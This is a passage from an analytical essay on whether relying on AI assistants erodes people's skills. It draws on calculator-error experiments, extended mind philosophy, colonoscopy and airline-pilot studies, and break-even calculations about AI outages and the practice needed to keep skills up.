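Some students got the age problem as a bare subtraction, and others got it as a question about their grandmother. In the second experiment, students were more likely to notice the errors in the age and division problems when the question described a real situation. Students who were better with numbers also noticed more errors. In a third experiment, the chance of winning a gift card made students more accurate overall but no more suspicious.

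The Conversation's *Would you notice if your calculator was lying to you* defends the students who missed their calculator's errors. They had nothing to lose by being wrong and no reason to distrust a calculator, and nobody has time to question every tool. This defence is right. It also shows that we can safely rely on calculators because they are reliable, and that their errors are often not easy to notice, as the calculator reply assumes they are.

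Most AI users have heard that AI makes mistakes, so they have more reason to be suspicious and might do better than these students did. But an AI system's mistakes may look more like 648 than like a grandmother aged 114. A wrong date in a fluent summary is plausible to a reader who doesn't know the right one. AI's reliability also varies by task. A current model will do school fractions almost without error but may miss an unusual clause in a contract. A user who has watched it get fractions right all week may be less inclined to check its work on the contract.

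### The reliability dilemma

In an essay, carlolc argues that deskilling is not a worry, whether or not an AI is reliable. If the AI is bad at a task, students still need the skill, at least to catch its mistakes. Those who haven't learned it will hand in poor work and get poor marks, and their wish to do well will make them learn it. If the AI is good at the task, students no longer need the skill and lose nothing by letting it go.

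If the AI is bad at a task, people will keep the skill out of need only if they find out that they need it. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot had an unreliable AI and exams that counted, so on carlolc's account they had good reason to learn the material themselves. They did worse anyway and didn't notice that they had learned less. They might have changed their habits after a year of poor marks, but there were only four sessions.

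An examiner may notice a mistake that the student misses. In Compact's *The Coming AI Cataclysm*, a university teacher describes two students who handed in memos summarizing the wrong reading, which had a title similar to the assigned one. The teacher spotted the mistake at once, as carlolc would expect. The students evidently had not, and they would have learned from a bad mark only that they had a problem.

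The essay accepts that a student may discover the need for a skill too late to learn it, and blames universities for letting students pass with shallow work. Much of the time that criticism is fair, and better exams would help. But outside education there is often no exam. Customer-support agents get quick feedback from customers, but someone who follows bad AI advice about a pension may not discover the mistake for twenty years.

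The dilemma also leaves out the hardest cases, in which the assistant is neither fully reliable nor plainly unreliable. Suppose an assistant makes one serious mistake in every 200 jobs and its user does two jobs a day, so that a mistake comes up about every 100 working days. If the user notices one in five, roughly the rate at which students questioned the age of 60, they will catch about one mistake every two years and miss four. One reminder in two years won't make anybody keep practising, and if the jobs are tax returns or prescriptions, the four missed mistakes could do a lot of harm. A worse assistant might do more to preserve the skill, because its user would have to correct it every day.

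Even people who notice a tool's errors may not change how they work. In the calculator experiments, students who noticed that the calculator had made an error kept using it as often as those who hadn't.

Noticing late would matter less if people could quickly get the skill back. The essay suggests that they could often learn it later, except in jobs where the machine may fail without warning and leave no time to catch up. The withdrawal tests don't show how quickly people recover a skill, but someone who once did a job well will probably relearn it faster than someone who never learned it. If so, the dilemma is more reassuring about deskilling than about never-skilling. That is awkward for the essay because it is about students, the people most at risk of never-skilling.

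However, carlolc's position may become stronger over time. As AI becomes reliable at more tasks, a person who stopped practising a skill too soon may find that they no longer need it.

If the AI is good at the task, people don't need the skill for that task. They may still need it for something else, such as working during an outage or learning a harder subject.

### Skills that lead to other skills

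Education Week (2008) reported that the national panel on mathematics teaching wanted pupils to become proficient with whole numbers, fractions and some geometry to prepare them for algebra. Even if AI does a pupil's fractions perfectly, the pupil will still need fractions for algebra a few years later. The case for reading is even clearer, because pupils need it to learn almost every other subject. An eleven-year-old who has AI summarize every text may get good marks that year but struggle with a history book at fifteen.

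AI can do the algebra too, as a defender of the reply might point out, but then the pupil also fails to learn whatever algebra leads to. The objection assumes that the pupil will eventually need or want to do something more advanced without AI. For a future engineer, that might be recognizing that a design makes no sense. A pupil who will never use algebra loses less by not learning it.

Some work exists only to build skills. The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by Willison (2026), calls student policy memos "gym tasks" because nobody needs the memos and students write them to get better at thinking. One reader of carlolc's essay similarly argued that a machine that lifts weights reliably does not remove the benefit of lifting them yourself. For tasks like these, we can learn almost nothing from the quality of the finished work about whether AI helped the student. In the essay, carlolc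 replies that writing is only one way to train judgment, and that students could learn by criticizing the machine's work instead.

Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) consider the worry about losing particular skills well grounded, but are less sure that using AI will erode basic cognitive abilities, because those abilities are hard to change in either direction. People who train on a cognitive task get better at that task but not much better at others. If that is right, a student who stops writing essays probably won't become less intelligent, but may well become worse at planning and revising an argument. This limited transfer also weakens the old defence of long division as general mental training. The case for learning fractions doesn't rely on such general benefits, because fractions are part of algebra.

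The objection applies much more to learners than to experts. A fifty-year-old accountant who has grown slow at fractions has already learned algebra and won't have to learn it again. Losing skill with fractions probably also matters less for the adults in Liu and colleagues' experiments than it would for a twelve-year-old. Calculator research fits this pattern because its one warning is about fourth grade and its advice is to teach the basics first.

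But experts are sometimes learners too. A doctor who takes up a new procedure builds on older skills, and a programmer who changes languages has to understand what the old code did. Every profession also needs new experts, who start as beginners. A firm whose senior lawyers can safely leave routine drafting to AI may still need its trainees to do some of it themselves.

### Where the saved effort goes

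In *On the Noble Uses of AI*, the philosopher Kevin Vallier argues that calculators have weakened our mental arithmetic, but mathematicians are better at mathematics than ever. Mathematicians gave up tedious work and used the time to solve harder problems. Vallier would hand over mechanical operations to AI but keep the ability to evaluate, choose and reason through hard cases. He admits that some people will waste the freedom this gives them.

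School research gives this reply modest support. According to Ellington, reviews from around 1980 found that pupils with calculators tried a wider range of methods and were more willing to attempt difficult problems, although their scores on problem-solving tests were not significantly different. In Ellington's own analysis, pupils who had calculators in both lessons and tests solved more problems, and those who had them only in lessons still did slightly better at problem solving than pupils who had never used one.

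Across a whole economy, new skills have often replaced old ones. The economist David Autor (2024) notes that typesetting and shoeing horses once paid well, while many of today's best-paid occupations, such as software engineering and oncology, did not exist until some innovation created a need for them. But the people who lost the old jobs did not necessarily get the new ones. Autor also observes that most air traffic controllers could fill in as crossing guards, but not the other way round. Saving effort on one job does not qualify a person for a harder one, which requires training that often goes to someone else.

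This premise is harder to satisfy with AI than with a calculator. A calculator does the arithmetic and leaves the harder problem to the person, but an AI system can often solve the harder problem too. A writer who no longer has to fix the formatting can spend the time on whether the argument is true, as Vallier hopes, or can ask the AI about that as well. People have done both. Contractor and Reyes's students used the time they saved on writing to read, while most AI users in the second fraction experiment simply took the answers.

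The saved effort can go into something other than a new skill. A nurse who finishes the paperwork an hour early and spends the hour with patients, or at home with family, may have made a very good exchange. But the employer may decide how that hour is used, and if it goes to more paperwork, the nurse may lose the skill without gaining a new one or any free time.

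## The extended mind reply: the tool is part of the thinker

People who give the calculator reply accept that the worker has lost 10 points of skill, but deny that it matters. On the more radical extended mind reply, the worker has lost nothing. If the AI has become part of the worker's mind, then the worker's own ability is the score of 85 with the AI, which has not changed. The score of 50 without the AI only shows how well one part of the worker does when another part is missing.

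This reply is based on Clark and Chalmers's argument in *The extended mind* (1998) that thinking sometimes happens partly outside the head.

### The parity principle and Otto's notebook

One of Clark and Chalmers's examples is Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. A player can rotate a shape in the imagination, which takes about a second, or press a button to rotate it on the screen, which takes about 0.3 seconds. Players often press the button to find out whether a shape will fit, instead of imagining the rotation. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button. If the implant's work counts as part of the player's thinking, they see no reason to treat the button differently just because it is outside the skull.

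According to the parity principle, something outside the head is part of a person's thinking if it does a job that we would readily call thinking had it happened inside.

Clark and Chalmers apply the same idea to beliefs. Inga hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, carries a notebook everywhere and writes down whatever he learns. He looks up the address and walks there too. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers think Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because the entry guides his actions just as Inga's memory guides hers.

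They don't think every notebook is part of its owner's mind. Four features of Otto's case make it convincing:

1. The notebook is constantly available, and Otto rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get the information easily.
3. He automatically trusts what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, which is why he wrote it down.

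Clark and Chalmers consider the first three crucial and the fourth debatable, since people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They don't require perfect access. Otto can't read his notebook in the dark, just as Inga can't consult her memory while asleep.

### What this would mean for withdrawal tests

Suppose an examiner takes Otto's notebook away and asks him where the museum is. He doesn't know, but on this theory the examiner has removed part of his memory. If an AI is part of its user in the same way, a withdrawal test measures the damage done by removing it rather than the user's ability. Clark and Chalmers come close to this conclusion when they write that removing the external part of such a system lowers its competence, just as removing part of the brain would. But they were defending a theory of the mind and did not discuss testing.

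Wheeler (2011), in *Thinking Beyond the Brain*, applied the theory to school exams. Wheeler argued that if a smartphone has become part of a student's mind, we surely want to allow it into the exam hall, because exams are meant to test the mind. There would be a stronger case for allowing a phone filled with a student's own notes than an ordinary calculator, although exam rules usually favour the calculator.

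Duncan Pritchard and Orestis Palermos reach a similar conclusion in *Should Students Use the Web During Exams?*, published in The Philosophers' Magazine. They suggest that barring Google from exams could be as backward as making students do mathematics while sitting on their hands. In an experiment they describe, children memorized a list, solved a mathematics problem and then tried to recall the list. Those who were not allowed to gesture while solving the problem recalled less. But Pritchard and Palermos say the online source must be reliable, and students must be able to notice when something is wrong with it and understand how its answers fit with what they already believe.

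None of these philosophers thinks that unaided tests are worthless. Wheeler accepts that examiners may sometimes want to test the "naked brain", and Clark and Chalmers agree that the abilities people carry everywhere are interesting in their own right. These philosophers were not writing about skills lost to AI. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, who do study the after-effects of AI, mention the extended mind theory but still distinguish the absence of a tool from a change in the person.

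That distinction is a problem for the reply, because Otto's notebook made up for a memory that had already failed, while the AI in the worked example caused the worker's skill to fall from 60 to 50. A defender could answer that a brain naturally does less of a job once a tool does more of it. Wheeler describes an experiment in which people typed forty trivia statements into a computer. Those who thought the computer would delete the statements remembered them better than those who thought it would save them, whether or not the researchers had asked them to remember. Further experiments suggested that people who don't remember a saved fact tend to remember where to find it, which Wheeler considers a sensible use of memory.

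The worker's brain may have adapted sensibly to the AI. But a division of labour that usually works well can work badly when the tool is missing. Under the extended mind theory, the worker and the AI can count as one thinker, but that thinker may be less well prepared than before.

The reply also does little to explain most withdrawal-test results, because people had used the AI too briefly for it to become a constant part of their lives. The reply is more plausible for the customer-support agents, some of whom had used their tool for months, but their unaided work had not become slower.

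### Whether a chatbot meets the four conditions

In 1998, Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably fail several of the conditions, except perhaps for someone unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. Many people now fit that description. Record and Miller report in *Taking iPhone Seriously* that Chalmers later saw an iPhone as an example of the extended mind, and that Clark agreed.

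Clark then turned to AI in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), published in *Nature Communications*. The paper says it is human nature to build "hybrid thinking systems" that include non-biological resources, and argues that recognizing this should change how we see both the threats and the promise of AI. According to *Doom Researching* (2026), Clark thinks AI systems can in principle become parts of an extended mind, but also calls for "extended cognitive hygiene", meaning that people should be as careful about which mental work they hand to AI as about what they let into their own heads.

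A chatbot on a phone is available almost everywhere, apart from occasional outages. But the first condition also requires habitual use, so it covers a programmer who consults an AI before nearly every change to a program but not someone who asks for a recipe once a week.

Most chatbots are easy enough to use to meet Clark and Chalmers's standard for access. Typing a question takes longer than remembering an answer, but they don't require speed. They imagine a woman, Lucy, whose memory is poorly connected to the rest of her brain, and conclude that she still believes what she can retrieve with reasonable ease.

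Automatic trust is harder to judge because many users have it and often shouldn't. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) identifies automatic acceptance as the main way teams of people and AI go wrong, and concludes that a well-used language model is "consulted, not extended". Clark's advice supports this. In Frankel (2025), *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, Clark recommends treating AI like a colleague who sometimes has great ideas and is sometimes "entirely off the rails". Clark would double-check the results even when an AI is only gathering public information. Anyone who follows this advice fails the third condition. But automatic trust may be reasonable for some tasks, such as school fractions, at which current models are very reliable.

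Chatbots usually fail the fourth condition, because the user has never seen the answer before, let alone endorsed it. Notes that the user wrote and then gave to the AI are an exception. Clark and Chalmers were willing to drop this condition, but doing so has odd results. The philosopher Robert Rupert imagined an Otto who can always ring directory assistance and believes whatever the operator tells him. If he needs no prior endorsement, he already knows every listed phone number. Skills raise a similar problem. A tourist whose phone translates Finnish can find out what a menu says, but few people would say the tourist can read Finnish.

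A heavy user who trusts a chatbot completely therefore meets the first three conditions, but one who checks its answers meets only the first two.

These may be the wrong conditions for AI. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, argue that these conditions suit passive tools such as notebooks, which add nothing of their own. Smooth use of a passive tool is a sign that the user is in control. But they describe a smart tennis racket that adjusts the player's movements without the player fully noticing, which may feel natural even though some of the control has passed to the racket. They think working with generative AI is closer to thinking with another person, as when a colleague supplies the word you were looking for and you adopt it as your own. If they are right, testing someone without AI may be more like testing a student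 without a clever friend, which hardly anyone regards as damaging the student. Clark and Chalmers would allow, though, that in an unusually close couple one partner can play the role of Otto's notebook for the other.

Other philosophers have loosened the conditions. Heersmink and Knight (2018), in *Distributed learning*, treat a tool's connection to a person as a matter of degree that depends on factors such as how accessible, trusted and personalized the tool is. A chatbot could then be partly integrated with its user, and a withdrawal test would remove something between a part of the mind and a piece of equipment. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers "AI extenders", an idea proposed by José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that does not require automatic trust. But it lists among the risks that the extended ability may waste away, so somebody who adopts this version can no longer say that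 the user has lost nothing.

In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) ask whether a language model's own thinking extends into a database of Clark's writings. They conclude that it does not in the system they built, partly because a separate program determines when to search the database. This is a different question from whether a chatbot extends the mind of its user.

### Tools that others can tamper with

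The philosopher Kim Sterelny raised an early objection in 2004, in an exchange with Clark that Record and Miller recount. Tools for storing information usually exist in a shared space where rivals can reach them. Someone could change the address in Otto's notebook, so Otto has to guard it against deception. Sterelny thought people don't normally need to guard their memory and senses like this, because natural selection has made them reliable. He considered this difference enough to conclude that notebooks aren't part of the mind.

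Clark replied that people can deceive our senses too, and that in ordinary life we rarely need to guard either our senses or our notebooks. But he conceded that if Otto became suspicious and started double-checking the notebook, it would then stop counting as an unproblematic part of his mind. A memory, by contrast, remains part of Inga's mind however much she doubts it. Clark accepted this difference because such suspicion is rare.

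Frankel describes an experiment that illustrates Sterelny's worry. In 2019, researchers at the University of Waterloo let volunteers type out a list of words to help them remember it, then secretly added a word. The volunteers were highly confident that the extra word had been there all along. Such trust makes the list a better candidate for being part of the mind, but it also left the volunteers vulnerable to tampering. An AI system is easier for others to tamper with than a notebook, because a company can change the system's answers without touching anything the user owns.

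### Record and Miller's objection

Record and Miller think Clark was wrong to treat checking as rare. Their example is driving with a phone's navigation app. Good drivers look over the route before leaving and compare the spoken directions with road signs. They ignore the app's instructions when they stop for fuel, and choose a lane themselves when the next instruction comes too late. Some drivers who trusted the app completely have driven onto train tracks or into the sea.

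On Clark's account, the app would be part of a reckless driver's mind but not a careful driver's. Record and Miller call this result strange, and they want to drop the trust requirement and reconsider the whole theory.

They distinguish monitoring a tool from actively checking it. A driver who glances at the phone to make sure it is still on is only monitoring it, which is compatible with trusting it. If most tools needed only monitoring, they say, their objection would largely disappear. But a driver who compares the phone's directions with road signs is actively checking, and they think such checking is very common in ordinary life.

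They add that the need for checking depends on the stakes. Someone watching a hospital drama needs little evidence to believe that an operation is safe, but a surgeon about to perform it needs a great deal. On Clark's account, a tool could then be part of a person's mind for a trivial task but not for an important one. For example, a lawyer might reasonably send a birthday greeting written by an AI without reading it, but check every clause of a contract the AI drafted. The AI would then be part of the lawyer's mind for the greeting but not for the contract.

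Record and Miller also use the fourth condition. Otto wrote his own notebook, but a navigation app gives its user directions they have never seen. A defender can reply that other people's endorsement is enough, but an algorithm may have produced the directions without anyone endorsing them. Either way, Record and Miller argue, the user often has to check whether the directions are trustworthy, which again conflicts with automatic trust. The same is true of a chatbot's answer.

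Clark has suggested that a person could use a tool responsibly without stopping to check it, because the brain constantly and unconsciously estimates how reliable its sources are. Record and Miller reply that responsible use sometimes requires a person to explain what is wrong, and a vague sense that a route looks odd doesn't explain it.

A second way out seems more promising. With practice, checking may become a habit, so that the driver automatically trusts the app together with the road signs. Record and Miller point out that some checks must stay deliberate, which is why pilots read checklists aloud during takeoff and landing. They also think this way out changes the theory dramatically, but they don't object. For AI, however, the change would make the user's own skill part of the system. An editor who automatically spots false claims in an AI's drafts can do so only because of what they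 know, so losing that knowledge would damage the extended mind itself.

Clark could also withdraw the concession to Sterelny. We sometimes distrust our memory or think we are seeing a mirage, but our memory and eyesight remain ours. By the parity principle, Otto's notebook could also remain part of him when he distrusts it. This would answer the complaint about careful users, but if trust isn't required, it becomes harder to say why a phone directory isn't also part of the mind.

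If a tool counts as part of the thinker only when its output is trusted without checking, the extended mind reply becomes weaker the more carefully someone checks an AI's work. The reply fits a user who sends out every draft unread much better than one who tests each claim, so it best excuses a loss of skill in the people who use AI least responsibly.

### Where the mind is and what is worth having

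Even if an AI can be part of its user's mind, it may not be a good part to have. An artificial leg might work as well as a natural one, but if it were leased, its owner could take it back.

The philosopher John Preston, whom Record and Miller cite, asked whether Otto's notebook cures him of his memory loss. Preston meant this as an objection to the theory, but the example also helps with the question of value. Suppose a doctor could give Otto a memory like Inga's. Otto would have good reason to accept, even if his notebook had always served him well and was part of his mind, because he could lose the notebook or someone could steal it.

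Clark and Chalmers point out that the brain is also at risk, from drinking too much or from injury. This is a fair reply to the objection that a removable thing can't be part of the mind, but it doesn't show that the tool is as safe as the brain. Most people recover from an evening's drinking by the next day, and nobody else can switch off their ability to do arithmetic, whereas an AI provider can switch off or change a service for all its users at once. Clark accepts part of this worry. He told Frankel that people who extend their minds into online services make themselves vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks that take those services offline.

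Heersmink and Knight also separate these questions. They report the philosopher Neil Levy's discussion of the worry that calculators and spellcheckers weaken people's own abilities. According to this worry, the loss matters because the tools are fallible and because being able to work without them is part of intelligence. In Heersmink and Knight's view, which abilities to teach depends on what we want people to be able to do and why. We could use a device for all our arithmetic and still value being able to do it in our heads.

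Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's surroundings may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If they are right, taking an AI away from someone who depends on it could be a serious harm. That is a reason not to do it lightly, and also a reason to care how much damage it would do. In the worked example, the worker's lost skill makes that damage 10 points worse, so the loss still counts even if a withdrawal test measures only damage.

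## When the assistance fails or is withdrawn

Even people who regard an AI as part of their own mind have to manage without it during an outage. To work out how much this matters, let A be assisted performance, U₀ unaided performance before the person adopted the AI, U₁ unaided performance afterward, and a availability. The person's average performance after adopting the AI is then

aA + (1 − a)U₁

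Someone who never adopts the AI scores U₀ every time, so adopting it gives a better average when

a > (U₀ − U₁) / (A − U₁)

The break-even availability is the skill the person has lost divided by how much the AI now adds to their score. For the worker whose unaided score fell from 60 to 50 and who scores 85 with the AI, this is 10/35, or about 29%. The customer-support agents did not slow down during outages, so measured by speed, any availability was enough for them to break even.

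### The break-even point in colonoscopy

In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors' unaided detection of adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Budzyń and colleagues cite a randomized trial in which the same device raised detection by about a fifth, which would bring 28.4% to about 34.1%. A hospital would therefore find more adenomas than it did before adopting the AI if it could use it for more than 6.0/(34.1 − 22.4), or about 51%, of its examinations.

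That figure is uncertain. If the 34.1% stays the same, the break-even would be 22% with a fall of 1.6 points, the smallest that fits the data, and 65% with a fall of 10.5 points, the largest.

The choice of assisted rate matters even more. In the Polish study itself, the rate with AI was 25.3%, lower than the original 28.4%, so no level of AI availability would be high enough to break even. The formula gives an impossible break-even availability of about 207%.

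The two results may differ partly because the doctors in the trial were already used to AI and did worse without it. If so, we should add the fifth to 22.4% instead of 28.4%.

| Assumption about detection with AI | Rate with AI | Break-even availability |
|---|---|---|
| A fifth above the original unaided rate | 34.1% | 51% |
| 8.1 points (the average gain in 20 trials) above the later unaided rate | 30.5% | 74% |
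| A fifth above the later unaided rate | 26.9% | None |
| The rate observed in Poland | 25.3% | None |

In *Will AI stretch our minds—or stunt them?*, the *Atlantic* essay that defends a version of the calculator reply, Appiah cites pooled data from 24,000 patients in which AI raised detection by roughly 20%. He concludes that the AI was plainly beneficial even if individual doctors became slightly less sharp. That follows if the 20% is a gain over what doctors could do before they had AI, but not if it is a gain over what they could do unaided after getting used to it. The Polish study had no control group, so it can't show which comparison applies.

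### When practice is worth its cost

A hospital that has adopted the AI can still pay to keep its doctors in practice. If practice preserves the whole skill and costs c per examination on average, it is worth paying for when

(1 − a) × k × (U₀ − U₁) > c

Here k is the ratio of the stakes on a job done without the AI to the stakes on an ordinary job. In colonoscopy k is probably close to 1, because a missed adenoma is equally dangerous whether or not the AI was available. If the AI is available 98% of the time, the benefit of preserving the skill is 0.02 × 1 × 6.0, or 0.12 percentage points. That is about one more patient with an adenoma detected per 830 examinations.

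Practice can easily reduce detection by more than that. Suppose the doctors practise by switching the AI off for some patients, and the detection rate with AI really is 34.1%. The rate is then 5.7 points lower in practice examinations. Switching the AI off for one examination in 50 lowers the average rate by 0.11 points, which is just worth it, but doing so for one in 20 lowers it by 0.28, which isn't. Nobody knows whether one in 50 would be enough to preserve the skill. Practice on a simulator would take up the doctors' time but wouldn't disadvantage any patients.

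A large k changes the answer. The table shows the benefit of preserving the same 6 points of skill, in points on an ordinary job.

| How much more is at stake without the AI (k) | Benefit at 98% availability | Benefit at 99.9% availability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.006 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.06 |
| 100 | 12 | 0.6 |

If the AI is available 98% of the time and k is 50, losing the skill does as much harm as it would if the AI were never available and k were 1. This can be true of a ship's officer who needs to navigate by hand only when the electronics fail near rocks. But a large k is a much better reason to practice the skill than to refuse the AI. With 98% availability and a rate of 34.1% with AI, the hospital would still do better to adopt it unless k were more than about 46.

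The benefit of practice does not depend on A, the score with the AI. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, reach the same result with a two-period model of a firm whose workers take over when its AI fails. The model separates an AI's capability (how good its work is when it functions) from its reliability (how often it functions). In the version where workers can't change employers, a more reliable future AI gives the firm less reason to preserve skill today, but a more capable one makes no difference. If the AI in the worked example improved from 85 to 95, the 10 points the worker lost would matter just as much on the days without it.

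Skill can also be harder to keep when the AI is more reliable. Singh and colleagues assume that workers build skill partly by taking over when the AI fails, so fewer failures mean less practice. At the rates of learning and forgetting they use for illustration, which are not measurements, a worker whose AI fails 45% of the time stays at the same skill level by being involved in 57% of the work. If the AI failed only 2% of the time, the worker would have to be involved in 97% of the work, and the firm would lose most of the convenience of having an AI. A firm could avoid this problem by training people separately from their daily work.

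### How often AI services are down

AI services work far more than half of the time. Anthropic (2026) reported that its chat website, claude.ai, was up for 98.82% of the 90 days to June 10, 2026 (about 25 hours of disruption) and 99.36% of the 90 days to August 26 (about 14 hours). OpenAI (2026) reported 99.91% for ChatGPT between December 2025 and March 2026, but that figure averages all subscriptions and models, so some customers may have had worse service.

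Uptime Institute's *As AI models improve, availability lags behind* (2026) describes the 99.05% availability of Anthropic's service to software developers in the 90 days to late April as substandard for business use. But on these figures, outages alone would not come close to outweighing the benefit of AI for the worker in the example. At 98.82% availability, the worker would average 84.6, and the lost skill would account for only 0.12 points of the shortfall from 85.

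Uptime doesn't fully measure availability, though, because an AI system can be running when a user is on a plane, when a client forbids AI, or when the system has lost access to something it needs. On November 12 and 13, 2026, Microsoft 365, a set of office programs including email, had a global outage. According to Dazio (2026), in *The Microsoft outage means no incessant email chimes or message pings*, it may have affected as many as 450 million paying customers. Anthropic (2026) recorded that the outage caused Claude's tools for Microsoft mail and calendars to fail on many requests for just over 24 hours. Even when Claude was running, it often couldn't help people with their Microsoft email.

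But plenty of work can wait. Someone whose AI fails at ten and works again at eleven can often write a report at eleven instead, with no loss of quality. For tasks like that, k is less than 1 and may be almost zero.

### Outages that reach everyone at once

The formula gives the same average whether 50 doctors each lose the AI on a different day or all lose it on the same day. In practice, losing it on the same day is worse. A hospital can send one doctor's urgent patients to a colleague whose software is working, but not when everyone's software fails together. The people who still have the skill are then suddenly needed everywhere.

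On the morning of September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that outages are common but simultaneous outages of all three are unusual. *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (Xinhua, 2026) reported that OpenAI blamed a routing error that lasted about half an hour, Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI reported an outage at its Memphis computing centre. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours.

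If three services each failed 1% of the time, independently of one another, all three would be down together for about 32 seconds a year. On September 3 their outages seem to have overlapped for around half an hour, about 60 years' worth at that rate. This is only weak evidence that the failures were connected, because the overlap could have been a coincidence and many users could still get through. SpaceXAI apologized to other companies that use its computing centre, but Xinhua found no public confirmation of a common cause.

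The damage seems to have been modest. *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), an article in the Slovenian magazine Monitor, counted Google's Gemini among the services that failed and remarked that the world had surprisingly not stopped. Most people in 2026 still remembered how to do their jobs without AI, and the outage lasted only a few hours. The same outage might do more harm in twenty years if many workers by then have never learned to do their jobs without it.

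### Failures in the hardest cases

The formula also assumes that the jobs left to the unaided person are ordinary, but they are often harder. In an example from Singh and colleagues, a driverless Waymo car handles most rides alone but calls a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous, so the specialist gets little practice on easy roads.

The gap between people who have kept a skill and people who haven't may also be wider on hard jobs. Suppose the worker in the example loses the AI only on the most difficult 2% of jobs, where a practised person scores 40 and an unpractised one 15. Losing the skill then lowers the worker's average score by 0.5 points instead of 0.2.

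Airline pilots have faced this problem for decades, because computers do most of the routine flying and the crew takes over when something unusual happens. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a simulator, turning off different parts of the automation and recording the pilots' errors. The pilots averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, most of them in highly automated planes.

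The pilots could still hold a course without the autopilot or the flight director, which shows the pilot which way to steer. They strayed off course on only one of 48 arrival assignments, although only two of the 16 said they ever practised this kind of flying. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were. When they flew an arrival, a landing approach and an aborted landing without the navigation computer, only one pilot made no significant errors. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three went below the minimum permitted height, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

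They still knew how to work the old navigation equipment, which 15 of the 16 tuned correctly. But they failed to check the chart regularly and work out what came next, which the computer normally did for them. All 16 had learned this kind of navigation in their early training, and none still practised it.

Casner and colleagues also tested three instrument failures, after secretly disabling the system that would have warned of them. When the altimeter gave false readings, every pilot said something was wrong, but 12 of the 16 still followed it until they were more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew on until the stall warning went off, and half of the pilots set it off at least four times.

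These pilots expected a warning that never came, which can be more dangerous than a known outage. In an experiment on reading mammograms cited by Budzyń and colleagues, doctors detected less when they expected AI support. A doctor who knows the software is off can search the screen more carefully, but one who wrongly believes it is on has no reason to.

The study of pilots shows which skills are weak, but can't show how much automation weakened them. It had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group who had always flown by hand. The copilot was also working with the researchers and held back advice that a real copilot would give. But Casner and colleagues describe a 1971 experiment that found a similar pattern. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard and then stopped them flying for four months. The pilots' handling of the controls held up well, but their memory for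 procedures and their sense of position declined markedly.

If AI users are like pilots, office workers may lose more skill than we would expect from how well pilots retain their manual flying skills, because most of what office workers hand over to AI is planning, remembering and diagnosing.

### Withdrawal for months or for good

An availability of 98% could mean half an hour without AI every day, a week without it every year, or 49 years with it followed by one without. The formula gives the same result for all three. People can usually wait out half an hour, but during a week-long outage, whoever is there has to do the work with whatever skill they have left. If the AI is gone for a year, how quickly people relearn matters most.

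Suppose the worker in the example has the AI for one year before the employer cancels the contract. If the lost skill returns steadily over five working days, one day's gain from the AI covers the shortfall. If the skill never returns, the shortfall cancels out the whole year's gain after two and a half years. Whether adopting the AI was a mistake could therefore depend almost entirely on how quickly the skill returns.

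If the assistance is withdrawn, a trainee who never acquired the skill has to learn it from the beginning, perhaps at an age when they have less time to study and higher living expenses. An employer that relied on such trainees could not solve the problem by giving them a few days of practice.

### Keeping the skill in some people

Appiah argues that many reserve skills don't have to be universal, as long as somebody has them. After neglecting celestial navigation (finding a ship's position from the sun and stars) for years, the US Naval Academy brought back basic training because it worried that an enemy might jam satellite navigation. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but a few who know how may be enough to guide a fleet.

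Keeping only some staff in practice can greatly reduce the amount of practice needed. For example, if a clinic has 20 doctors, and one case in ten is urgent while the rest can wait a day, two doctors who stay in practice can handle the urgent cases during a one-day outage. The clinic then needs a tenth of the practice it would take to maintain the skill in all 20. The other 18 lose a skill that the clinic doesn't need them to have.

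The arrangement works only if the people who have stayed in practice can be reached in time. A navigator can take an hour to fix a ship's position for everyone aboard, but a pilot with a faulty altimeter can't send for a colleague. It also depends on how long the outage lasts. After a month, cases that could wait a day will have become urgent, and two doctors will not be enough.

Employers may also rely on one another to maintain the reserve. Singh and colleagues find that when workers can change jobs, one of two identical firms may invest in skill while the other hires from the resulting pool of skilled workers. This saves the second firm money in normal times, but in an outage that affects both firms, the first will need its skilled workers itself. However, a firm may also invest in skill to attract workers, who like jobs in which they keep learning.

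### Drills and second suppliers

Appiah suggests regular drills, like pilots' simulator sessions, for people who must keep a skill themselves. But a drill can leave out part of the skill. Eleven of the pilots in the 747 study sometimes flew by hand to stay sharp, but with the flight director still showing them which way to steer. Casner and colleagues think this probably does too little to maintain the skill of reading the instruments. Similarly, a writer who always asks AI for an outline and then drafts the text alone practises writing sentences but not planning.

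Seven of the 16 pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher courses. They handled the three instrument failures no better than the other pilots did. The researchers suspect that such courses repeat a few familiar failures and don't prepare pilots for new ones. With so few pilots, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a reason to vary drills and not to announce in advance what will go wrong.

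How often people need to practise depends on the skill, and flying rules already reflect this. A pilot who hasn't flown for almost two years may still fly in good visibility without passengers. Flying by instruments alone takes more thinking, and pilots may no longer do it after six months without flying. Casner and colleagues recommend more frequent practice in navigation and in diagnosing failures, and suggest that computer simulators may be good enough for this.

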